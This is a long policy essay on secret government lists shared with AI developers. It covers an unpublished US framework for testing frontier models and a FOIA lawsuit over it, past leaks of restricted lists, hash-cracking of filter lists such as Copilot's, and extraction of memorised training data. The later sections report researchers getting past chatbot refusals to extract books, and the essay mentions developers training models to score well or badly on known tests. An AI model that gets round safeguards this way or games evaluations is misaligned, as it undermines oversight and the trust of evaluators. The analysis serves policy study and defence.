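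The proposed remedy is to guarantee quick decisions and to lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The exemption would have helped once COVID-19 was plainly spreading. It would help less in the first days of an outbreak, when scientists need to share data to find out whether the outbreak is significant. The board could let them share first and review the decision afterwards, but this would sometimes release data that it would have preferred to restrict.

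Gatekeepers may also favour familiar countries and institutions. A virologist at a small university in a poor country may have a good reason to see a file but no affiliation that a committee in Geneva recognises. To address this, IBBIS accepts an explanation in place of an affiliation and gives reasons when it refuses. The proposal for data levels offers appeals and a subsidised platform, but leaves open whether foreign scientists could use an American platform. Its authors hope that every country with major biological laboratories will adopt similar rules. Until then, strict American rules might exclude some foreign scientists without restricting the same kind of data from laboratories abroad.

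Another objection is that similar data is already public. The Microsoft team considered this when deciding whom to tell about the weakness, and reasoned that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours already knew enough to be included. Jake Beal, a co-author of the study, told Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* that there was no point in shutting out people who already had the knowledge.

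Those who proposed the data levels reply that nobody can recall data once it is online, so officials should concentrate on data that does not exist yet. Measurements of how viruses behave are expensive and take expertise to produce, so controlling new ones is feasible. This reply is reasonable if new measurements add a lot to what is already available. They admit that some models predict a virus's fitness from its sequence alone, and that they will have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from ordinary sequences.

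The reply is less useful for an indicator list, because many of the facts on it may have been freely available in libraries for decades. The test behind IBBIS's tiers fits such a list better. Officials could ask how much work each version of the list would save someone who already had the public sources, and give a developer the detailed version only if they trusted the developer to protect what it adds to those sources.

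## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

IBBIS tells applicants what it will check and why it turns them down, but the US government has been less open about its newest arrangement with AI developers. Since August 2026, officials have had written rules for examining the most capable AI models before release. They have shown them only to companies they chose, although one official called the rules unclassified. A nonprofit has sued for the rules under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which allows anyone to request federal records. The case may show how far FOIA lets the government withhold unclassified information.

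### What the June order asked for

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, deals mainly with the ability of AI models to attack and defend computer systems. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures this ability, and to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

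The agencies are to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* takes this to include the threshold, which is also classified, but the wording is narrower. An agency could tell a developer that its model is covered without revealing the threshold or how close the model came to it. A lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *June EO a ‘Continuation of White House Approach to AI Lawyer Says* (2026) wondered what companies would learn about why their models were or were not covered.

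The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model after the government but before the public. This early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers have it. An earlier plan allowed the government 90 days, according to Mondaq.

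The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without authority from Congress, and the order cites no statute that would grant it. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also warned that federal systems full of sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. Companies would have to trust the government with their secrets, which is the reverse of the problem with the indicator list.

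### What officials showed the companies

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. When reporters asked about the contents on August 3, an official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" things to everyone merely because they were unclassified. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details.

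Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives some details from people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

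The reported definition is hard to reconcile with the order. Coverage under the order depends on a classified threshold for cyber ability, whereas "national security risks" could include much else, such as help with biological weapons. If the accounts are right, even a company that has read the framework cannot tell from it whether its next model is covered, and publishing the text would not settle the question for anyone else.

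The request for nearly finished models makes sense because a model can gain abilities late in development that tests of an early version would miss. But testing this late leaves little time to correct anything the government finds. The framework would also limit employees' access during the last month of development, when a developer would normally have many of them testing and adjusting the model.

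The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. These are the models a developer is least able to withdraw if a danger appears later. Officials told companies at the August 4 meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

### GOLD EAGLE

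The order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which federal agencies announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, has a separate purpose. It is supposed to coordinate companies' searches for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. A company that joins should avoid some duplicated work and get confirmed reports and patches sooner. The exact terms are unknown. According to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), the only written information the agencies gave the public at the launch was a two-page press release.

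Companies also get legal protection from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats and exempts what they give the government from public disclosure. A senior official said GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit that is suing to obtain the framework. But the act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it twice for short periods, the second ending on September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a bill that would extend it only to December 11.

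By September the clearinghouse was using VINCE, an existing platform for reporting vulnerabilities, instead of the broader system that officials had described in July, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Commentators doubted that the team behind VINCE could handle the number of flaws that AI can find, and worried that a single store of unfixed flaws would become a target. The secrecy is at least temporary, since a flaw report loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the patch.

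### How FOIA treats controlled information

A federal agency that receives a FOIA request must release the records unless one of nine exemptions applies. FOIA does not cover private companies' files. A journalist could not use it to get the nuclear list from Anthropic, but could ask NNSA for its copy.

A CUI marking does not by itself exempt a record from release under FOIA. Under the CUI regulation, agencies decide based on the record's contents and FOIA's nine exemptions, whether or not the record is marked. Controlled information usually gets its protection from the law behind its category. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from release, and agencies can cite it for UCNI, Safeguards Information and Sensitive Security Information because Congress wrote a secrecy provision for each. CUI Basic is less certain because some of its categories rest on statutes that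 qualify, while others rest on a regulation or policy, which is not enough for Exemption 3.

Agencies could once fall back on an exemption for personnel rules, which many courts read broadly enough to cover internal documents that might help people evade the law. The Supreme Court ended this in 2011, in Milner v. Department of the Navy, when it refused to let the Navy use that exemption to withhold maps showing the danger from explosives stored at a base in Washington State. If no secrecy statute covers an agency's indicator list for a new danger, the agency may therefore have to classify the list or show that another exemption applies, such as the one for law enforcement records. Promising to keep the list confidential or marking every page would not be enough.

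An agency that withholds a record must still release any part it can reasonably separate. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), Protect Democracy reminded officials of this and asked for a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent that request on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved in each and the legal authority for both. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office would not accept a request sent as an attachment. Such delays are common, and the government's backlog of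 FOIA requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

The group sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the release of the records by the end of the month. It argued that the president had classified only the benchmark, and that the framework appeared to be unclassified because an official had said so and companies had seen it. In a joint report to the court in mid-September, the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority.

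On October 30 ONCD replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its index.

| Records withheld | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
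| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a model, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as coming despite a September agreement. But if that agreement only narrowed the request, officials could still claim exemptions.

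Although the records are secret, the index shows that the earliest message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules for it. The government pointed to a draft executive order to show the legal authority for both programmes. This suggests that the agencies found no separate legal opinion, though a truly voluntary programme might not need one. The index lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies have no such document or their search missed it.

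### Whether the exemptions fit

Exemption 1 covers records that officials have properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. ONCD wrote that disclosing the material could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which comes close to the standard for Top Secret. If the framework was Top Secret in August, company staff without clearance should not have seen it. Yet a White House official spoke of it as unclassified the day before a meeting with industry, which is hard to reconcile with Top Secret status.

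The official may have been wrong or imprecise. Or the document may contain a few classified details about the benchmark, which the companies did not see. In that case ONCD should release the rest, unless secret and harmless material is mixed throughout the seven pages, which seems unlikely for a set of procedures.

Officials may instead have classified the framework after discussing it with several companies. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA, if officials have not already released the information to the public. The agency must decide document by document, and its head, deputy head or senior classification official must personally take part in each decision or direct it. If that happened here, the government would have to explain why its procedures became dangerous only after those discussions.

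The official's remark is unlikely to decide the case by itself. Judges usually accept officials' detailed sworn explanations on national security matters, and an anonymous comment about a document's status reveals nothing about its contents. But a judge can ask who classified the framework and when, and can read the seven pages in private. Knowing the date of classification would clear up much of the confusion.

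Exemption 5 protects internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision. It suits the draft executive order better than the framework, which the White House had described as complete. The government could answer that the text was still changing, since Forlini described what the companies reviewed on August 4 as the current draft. But showing the framework to companies weakens the claim that it was internal. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply Exemption 5 to papers that the Interior Department had exchanged with Native American tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. The AI companies were presumably also pursuing theirs when they reviewed the framework.

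The government bases its Exemption 3 claim on the 2015 act behind GOLD EAGLE. That act protects cyber threat information that outsiders give to the government, so it is a poor fit for a framework that officials wrote themselves, unless the framework includes such information from companies.

Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, looks like the best argument for withholding the messages about trusted partners. The government says the partners came from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes, and businesses normally keep such lists private. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these claims.

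### Secret tests and secret rules

Officials have said little in public about why the framework should be secret, and the White House declined to comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Even so, there are obvious reasons to hide the benchmark. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score well or badly on them. As with the nuclear list, the experts' choice of what to include is also valuable, because a hostile government could learn from it which attacks the NSA takes most seriously.

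That reasoning does not extend to most of the rules. Knowing how long a review lasts, which officials conduct it or what a company has to submit would not help anyone attack a power grid. Officials could black out passages that might deserve protection, such as the details of how developers store models during the review. The names of trusted partners are also sensitive, because a thief could use them to learn which organisations hold a powerful unreleased model, but publishing the criteria for becoming a partner carries much less risk.

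It is harder to decide how much to tell developers about the threshold. A developer that knew it exactly could avoid a review by adjusting its model to score just below it, but developers cannot plan a release if they know nothing about it. Officials could tell each developer its own result and roughly how far the model was from the threshold, which the order seems to permit.

Secret rules also divide companies into those that know them and those that do not, as *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026) complains in support of the lawsuit. Chavez invests in and founds AI startups, including one that sends each task to the most suitable frontier model. The review matters to such a business even if it never trains a model, because it depends on other companies' models. Chavez points to June, when the government's export order removed two Anthropic models from the market at about ninety minutes'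 notice and access to one of them returned first to roughly 100 organisations on a private list. He argues that secret rules favour established companies, because startups have no lobbyists and no seat at the meetings.

Chavez has a financial interest in the outcome and gives no figures for investment lost. Many companies with less advanced systems also seem likely to fall outside the framework, according to Axios' sources. But a small developer whose next model might be covered is still at a disadvantage, because it has to decide whether to approach the government without knowing what the review would cost or whether its engineers could keep working. It can ask, but only by telling officials about an unreleased product. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by contrast, had a chance to comment on the draft.

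The unfairness would matter less if companies could safely ignore the framework. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks reputational damage and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether that description is accurate. If it is, the argument for publication is much stronger, because companies should be able to read rules they cannot realistically refuse.

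More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*), and Democrats were still pressing for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, raises the unanswered question of whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which an allied country that tests models itself would need to know.

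Other critics would rather have a civilian agency do the testing. Before the president signed the order, the James Madison Institute argued that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already ran voluntary tests of models and needed no new legal powers to do so. The centre's founding director, Jake Taylor, has since called for public, standardised testing tools, and thinks trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of disclosure. Public tools would help small developers check their own models, though developers could also train models to pass the tests.

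Moving the work to a civilian agency would not by itself make the rules public. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements that NIST, the centre's parent body, made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. Senator Mark Warner has instead proposed a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. This would be harsher on developers, but the basic obligations would be in a statute that anyone could read.

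The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would keep the tests classified but make other parts of the process more open. Its main objection is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organisation does.

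The assessors would be independent of the developers but not of the government that funds them. They would probably be better at finding a technical error than at resisting a politically motivated decision, and they would add work to a review that lasts at most 30 days. Published criteria would do more to limit favouritism, because a water company that met them and was refused early access could show that officials had broken their own rules. The order gives the company no right to sue, so it would have to take its complaint to Congress or the press.

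## What happened to earlier lists that companies held

Anthropic had NNSA's nuclear list by August 2025, and companies first saw the finished AI framework a year later. Companies have not held either long enough for anyone to know how well such material stays secret. Airlines, banks and makers of routers and web filters have held restricted government lists for much longer, and several of those lists became public. One airline left a copy on an exposed server. In other cases, a company built the list into a product and someone extracted it.

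### The no-fly list on a test server

The US no-fly list names people the government bars from commercial flights. A companion "Selectee" list names people who must go through extra screening. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government gave each airline a copy of both lists to check against its passengers' names.

In 2009 and 2010, TSA took over watch-list checks from the airlines under a programme called Secure Flight. An airline now sends TSA each passenger's name, date of birth and sex. TSA compares these with its lists and tells the airline whether it may issue a boarding pass, so the airline doesn't need to see the lists themselves.

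In January 2023 a Swiss hacker known as maia arson crimew nevertheless found a copy belonging to CommuteAir, a regional airline that flies for United. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hacker finds copy of TSA no-fly list on exposed cloud storage* (2023), crimew found the server through a search engine for servers exposed to the internet. It held a file labelled "NoFly.csv" and the private details of almost 1,000 employees. The server also held login details for more than 40 cloud storage areas, as Security Boulevard's *US No-Fly List Leaked via Airline Dev Server by @_nyancrimew* (2023) reports. CommuteAir confirmed that the data was genuine and came from a 2019 version of the list. It described the server as a misconfigured development server used for testing, according to EM360Tech's *Hacker exposes TSA's No Fly list unsecured AWS server*.

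Reports of the list's size differ, probably because they count different things. A congressman quoted in The Record's *Congressman ‘coming for answers’ after ‘no-fly list’ hack* said the no-fly list had more than 1.5 million entries, while Security Boulevard counted more than 1.8 million across the two lists. The number of people is smaller because one person can have several entries under different aliases and spellings.

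CommuteAir's copy of the list was made in 2019, about nine years after TSA took over the matching, so it was not left over from the old system. Airlines were evidently still able to get the list then, perhaps for other uses such as checking their own staff. Someone at CommuteAir put real data on a test server, where it remained more than three years later. Secure Flight removed the airlines' main reason for holding the list, but it did not end every delivery or delete the copies airlines already had. An agency that takes over the matching must also stop sending out the list and get each holder to search its backups and test machines, though the agency can hardly check that the search was thorough.

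The law did not prevent this. TSA treats the list as Sensitive Security Information, which airlines must protect or face civil penalties, and it opened an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2023). But an engineer who needs realistic test data may not think about penalties. AI developers run many tests that need realistic data, and a file of labelled prompts is just as easy to copy to the wrong machine.

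### A text file in an Australian web filter

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) kept a confidential list of web pages with prohibited content, including child abuse material. It gave the list to the makers of approved filters, which parents could install. The government was also testing a scheme that would have made every internet provider block the listed pages. In March 2009 WikiLeaks published a list of 2,395 pages, according to ZDNet's *Wikileaks spills ACMA blacklist*.

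The responsible minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that this was ACMA's list, though he accepted that the two had some addresses in common. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a campaign group opposed to the scheme, thought he was probably right, but only in a narrow sense (*Answering a few questions about the leaked blacklist*). The leaked list was longer than the one ACMA had reported at the time, by more than 1,000 pages according to Computerworld's *Australia's Web blacklist leaked*. However, the dates on which entries were added closely matched ACMA's own figures, so the group suspected that a filter maker had added some entries of its own or kept some that ACMA had since dropped. In Gelineau's (2009) *Australian Internet 'blacklist' prompts concern*, a manager at a dentist's office on the leaked list said that ACMA had confirmed her site's inclusion.

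WikiLeaks soon published newer versions of the list, including one dated March 18, 2009, along with instructions for extracting it from a free trial of one filter. Crikey reported that a reasonably technical person could extract a file named "Websites_ACMA.txt". The filter's maker quickly released a version that resisted this method, which protected later editions of the list, but earlier ones were already online. It is unclear whether WikiLeaks' original source used the same method or worked for a filter company, as Computerworld suggested.

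ACMA had threatened to fine people A$11,000 a day for linking to pages on the list, and the anonymous posters gave this as their reason for publishing it. The threat of fines therefore gave someone a motive to leak the list, but did little to deter an anonymous source using a website in Sweden. A list of warning signs for extremism could easily provoke a similar leak, though few people would leak a list of nuclear indicators to protest censorship.

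The leak also exposed mistakes. Besides the dentist, the list included a tour operator and some poker sites, whose owners had no way to appeal. ACMA could have found some of these mistakes without a leak by letting independent reviewers see the list.

### The German list in home routers

Germany's Federal Department for Media Harmful to Young Persons (BPjM) tried harder to hide its list. It gave search engines and makers of routers and filters a set of hashes, fixed-length codes computed from the web addresses. When the filter was on, the router computed the hash of each website address a user visited and blocked the site if the hash was on the list. BoxMatrix's *BPJM*, an enthusiasts' guide to one brand of router, notes that manufacturers received the database free and that its contents were confidential. Courts refused to let lawyers see the list because it would be a concentrated guide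 to illegal sites, according to Motherboard's *Germany is threatening the new Geocities over a secret censorship list*.

In 2014 an anonymous hacker copied the file from a router and decoded it. In *Interview with BPjM-Leaker*, the hacker says this was easier than most first-semester computer science homework, and describes guessing a few websites likely to be on the list and hashing them in different ways until the codes matched. The agency had applied MD5, a common hash function, to the address without its "www" and had hashed the rest of the path separately. Extracting the file and working this out took two evenings. The hacker then spent several months, though not many hours in all, collecting long lists of existing websites, hashing each one and looking for matches.

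Techdirt's *German Government Tries To Censor Publication Of Its List Of Censored Websites* (2014) puts the list at more than 3,000 addresses, while Motherboard gives both nearly 3,000 and around 3,700. Only 50 to 60% of the websites still had the content they were listed for. Some entries blocked nothing because officials had typed a stray slash at the end of the address, which produced a hash that no real page would match. The router makers could not have noticed this, since they saw only the hashes.

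German regulators asked the website's American host to take down the decoded list. The host and the hacker agreed to remove it for the time being, according to *BPjM-Leak*, but other sites had already copied it.

Campaigners later published another secret German blocklist, which belonged to the CUII, a private body set up by internet providers and copyright holders. lina.sh's *CUII gives up* says that the campaigners exposed dozens of wrongful or outdated blocks, and that the CUII now coordinates blocking only after a court order. The leak seems to have improved the system, but a leak is less likely to help when the entries on a list are themselves dangerous.

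### Why guessing defeats a hash

Suppose the bakers' guild wants a kitchen gadget to recognise its secret fruit without containing the fruit's name. The guild numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and starts with a total of 0. For each letter of the word, it multiplies the total by 33, adds the letter's number and keeps the last four digits of the result. For "pear", the totals are 16, 533, 7590 and 0488, so the guild stores 0488 in the gadget.

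A rival who opens the gadget finds the code and the rule for computing it. The code alone does not reveal the fruit, but the rival can apply the rule to every fruit in a cookbook and see which one produces the same code.

| Guess | Code | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 8738 | No |
| plum | 8766 | No |
| fig | 6838 | No |
| cherry | 3453 | No |
| pear | 0488 | Yes |

A real hash function is much harder to run backwards, but this doesn't hinder the rival, who only runs it forwards. The rival's work depends mainly on how many guesses are plausible. For the German list, the plausible guesses were the websites that existed. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possibilities, which a computer making a billion guesses a second can try in ten seconds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, has warned companies about hashed personal data for years, most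 recently in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) reports that the FTC called the idea that hashing preserves privacy "as old as it is flawed".

GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had the same weakness in 2021. It came with a list of 1,170 banned words stored as hashes, and Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found the list and decoded much of it. NYU Tandon's *Banned* says the list was meant to stop Copilot from responding to or producing offensive terms, but also contained words such as "Israel", "communist" and "liberal".

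Copilot's hash was only 32 bits long, allowing about 4.3 billion different codes. Dolan-Gavitt, under the username moyix, posted a program that tries every combination of 11 letters, about 3.7 quadrillion in all. If the codes are evenly spread, around 850,000 of those combinations share each one. The program cannot identify the banned word among them, but nearly all are gibberish, so a person can pick out the real word. Trying a dictionary of 200,000 words is easier still, because there is only about a 1 in 20,000 chance that any of them matches a given code by accident. A commenter on the program then found a shortcut that searched all the 11-letter combinations in about a minute on an ordinary processor.

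A longer hash would remove the accidental matches, but that would only make an attacker more certain that a matching guess is correct. A slower hash function would delay the attacker, but it would also slow down the product. Engineers often add random characters, called a salt, to passwords before hashing them, so that an attacker cannot use a table of hashes prepared in advance. However, a product that checks its list without contacting a server has to contain the salt, so anyone who takes the product apart has it too.

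Hashing is also a poor fit for indicator lists because a hash matches only if the user's text is identical to the entry, apart from simple tidying such as converting capitals to lowercase. An entry has to be short and ordinary to match what people type, which makes it easy to guess. A long, unusual sentence would be safe from guessing but would almost never match anything. Combining several terms adds little protection. There are about 167 billion ways to choose three terms from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a computer making a billion guesses a second could try them all in less than three minutes.

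Encrypting a list doesn't keep it secret if the product has to decrypt it on the customer's device. The forum discussion *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters* is about filter lists that someone decrypted from Apple's AI features. One participant thought the lists included words that the image generator would not draw. Encrypted matching differs because it keeps the secret needed for the comparison away from whoever holds the product.

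### Bank requests and threat signatures

Two other programmes that share sensitive lists with companies have no comparable loss on the public record. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, runs the first. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets FinCEN ask banks about people suspected of terrorism or money laundering. FinCEN normally sends a batch of names to thousands of financial institutions every two weeks. Each one searches its accounts from the past year and certain transactions from the past six months, and generally has 14 days to report any match. Unless FinCEN instructs otherwise, the bank searches only once and need not check future customers against the names. Federal rules restrict what else a bank may do with the names, and largely forbid it to tell anyone that FinCEN has asked about a person.

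The second programme, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, gave sensitive and classified threat signatures to a few accredited companies, mostly large telecommunications firms. A threat signature is a technical detail that identifies an attack, such as the address of a server that controls malicious software. Cleared staff used the signatures in secure facilities to filter the traffic of paying customers, who were protected without seeing the list. A chatbot's customers are in a similar position when the developer runs a content classifier on its own servers.

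The short useful life of the entries explains the better record more convincingly than accreditation or legal penalties do. A bank that has finished its search has little reason to keep the names in a working system, and attackers change their servers so often that last year's signatures are much less useful. Also, neither programme put its list into a product that customers could take home and open. Accreditation and penalties do not fit all the cases. FinCEN sends its requests to thousands of institutions, far more than ever received the German list, and does not give their staff security clearances, while penalties also applied to the no-fly list.

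These lists may also have leaked without any public report, so the absence of reported leaks is only weak evidence that they stayed secret. A criminal who learned from a bank employee that FinCEN was asking about him would quietly move his money, and the bank might never find out why. If only one leak in ten became public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9^5) that five separate leaks produced no public report.

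Leaks can also come from the agency. In the best-known leak involving FinCEN, one of its officials gave a journalist reports that banks had filed about suspicious transactions. An agency concerned about leaks by a developer's engineers should also consider the risk of leaks by its own staff.

### The 2015 law on cyber threat indicators

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse relies, protects companies from lawsuits for sharing cyber threat indicators with the government or each other, but only if they first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act also requires federal agencies to set up procedures for giving companies classified, declassified and unclassified indicators.

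If the Senate's bill to extend the act to December 11 became law, the act has less than a week left as of early December. Otherwise, it lapsed on September 30. Information that companies had already shared under the act would stay protected after a lapse, but a company deciding whether to share something new would need legal advice.

The act's definition of a cyber threat indicator includes information about ways to defeat a security control. A description of how users got past a chatbot's safeguards to write malicious software might qualify, although this is untested. A list of nuclear or biological terms almost certainly would not. An agency that shares such a list has to rely on the controls attached to it and on its agreement with the developer, whether or not Congress renews the act.

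### From routers to chatbots

These cases are most relevant to AI products that run on the customer's own machine. A developer that put an indicator list into a phone app, or released it as a file of banned terms with an open-weight model, should expect someone to extract it. Hashing the list would delay this by a few evenings. People working in their spare time with ordinary equipment cracked both the German and Copilot lists, and the AI systems of late 2026 could do much of the same work for someone with less skill.

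Most chatbots run on the developer's servers, so a customer cannot copy the files as the German hacker did. The CommuteAir case is the closer parallel, because the danger comes from spare copies inside the company. A developer can reduce that danger by using invented entries on its test machines and deleting files it no longer needs. As with Secure Flight, the agency could instead keep the list and answer questions about it, but the developer would then have to send the agency its customers' conversations or something computed from them.

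These cases are much less informative about lists that a model has learned during training. The Australian filter and the German routers stored entries that someone could copy or test one at a time, and each test gave a yes-or-no result. A trained content classifier has no file of entries, and it also responds to wording that nobody put on the list. These differences might make the list harder to recover, or they might give a patient user more clues.

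Nobody can calculate from these cases how likely a leak is, because they are known only through publicity and nobody has counted the restricted lists that companies have kept safely for decades. The people responsible were also unusual in that they all wanted others to know what they had found. The German hacker was curious, crimew cited boredom, and the Australian posters were protesting. Someone who extracted nuclear indicators to avoid them would keep quiet, and the developer might go on relying on the list for years without knowing that its most dangerous users had read it.

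## What a trained classifier or model reveals about its list

The list changes how a trained model behaves, so people can learn about the list by observing the model. Unlike the German routers, the model contains no file of entries, so how much they learn depends on where the developer put the list and how much of the system they can access.

### Where the list ends up

Suppose the bakers' guild expands its list to 50 secret ingredients and gives it to a chatbot company. The company's simplest option is to put all 50 in the instructions of a content classifier, a general-purpose model that reads them each time it checks a conversation. Any employee with access to the instructions can read the list. Customers don't have that access, and a classifier that returns only "concerning" or "benign" can't repeat its instructions to them. Putting the entries in the chatbot's own instructions is riskier,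 because the chatbot writes free text and may repeat them. Someone who obtained only the classifier's weights would learn nothing about the guild, because the instructions are stored in a separate file.

The company could instead write a few hundred labelled conversations and train the content classifier on them. These examples reveal at least as much as the list to an employee who can open them, because they also include the near misses. But the finished classifier does not need them, so the company can lock them away or delete them, leaving only small changes to the classifier's weights.

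The list can also influence the main model. If the company trains the chatbot to refuse questions about the 50 ingredients, traces of the list end up in the product customers use. If the company instead uses the list to filter the training text, the chatbot is trained on cookbooks with some pages missing, and never on the list itself. A customer might notice that it can answer questions about every fruit juice except smoked pear, but a chatbot can have the same gap without any filtering. Comparing the text before and after filtering reveals more. An employee can do this, and so can anyone else if the company publishes its training data and the originals are on the web.

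| Where the list is | What a user could learn | What an employee with access could learn | What a holder of the weights could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier's instructions | Which topics it reacts to, if the reaction is visible | Every entry | Nothing about the list |
| Training examples | Nothing directly | The entries and the near misses | Some examples, if the model memorised them |
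| Content classifier's weights | Which topics it reacts to, if the reaction is visible | The same, with exact scores | The same, with no limit on questions |
| Main model, through refusals | Which topics it declines | The refusal examples | Some refusal examples, if the model memorised them |
| Main model, through filtered data | Gaps in its knowledge | The removed documents | The gaps, measured more precisely |

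Information can leave a trained model in several ways. The model may repeat text it memorised. Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in the training data. Model extraction copies a model's behaviour from its answers, though *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also counts recovering training data as a form of model extraction.

### Memorised text

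In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The passages included phone numbers, computer code and long random identifiers, and each appeared in only one training document. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text word for word from ChatGPT, a commercial product.

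*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of each of 200 books they had memorised. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely.

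*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They then measured the share of the book that came back in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter book, it was 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. The Claude and GPT models refused at first, so the researchers had to get past their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the scores are not a ranking. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less.

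A famous novel is a poor stand-in for an indicator list because copies and quotations of it are all over the web, and because the researchers knew how it began and could check the result against the real text. Someone looking for the guild's list doesn't know its first line and can't tell whether a plausible answer is correct. Even a correct answer may not have come from the list. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from a model's training data, and the newly trained model could still complete a significant share of them.

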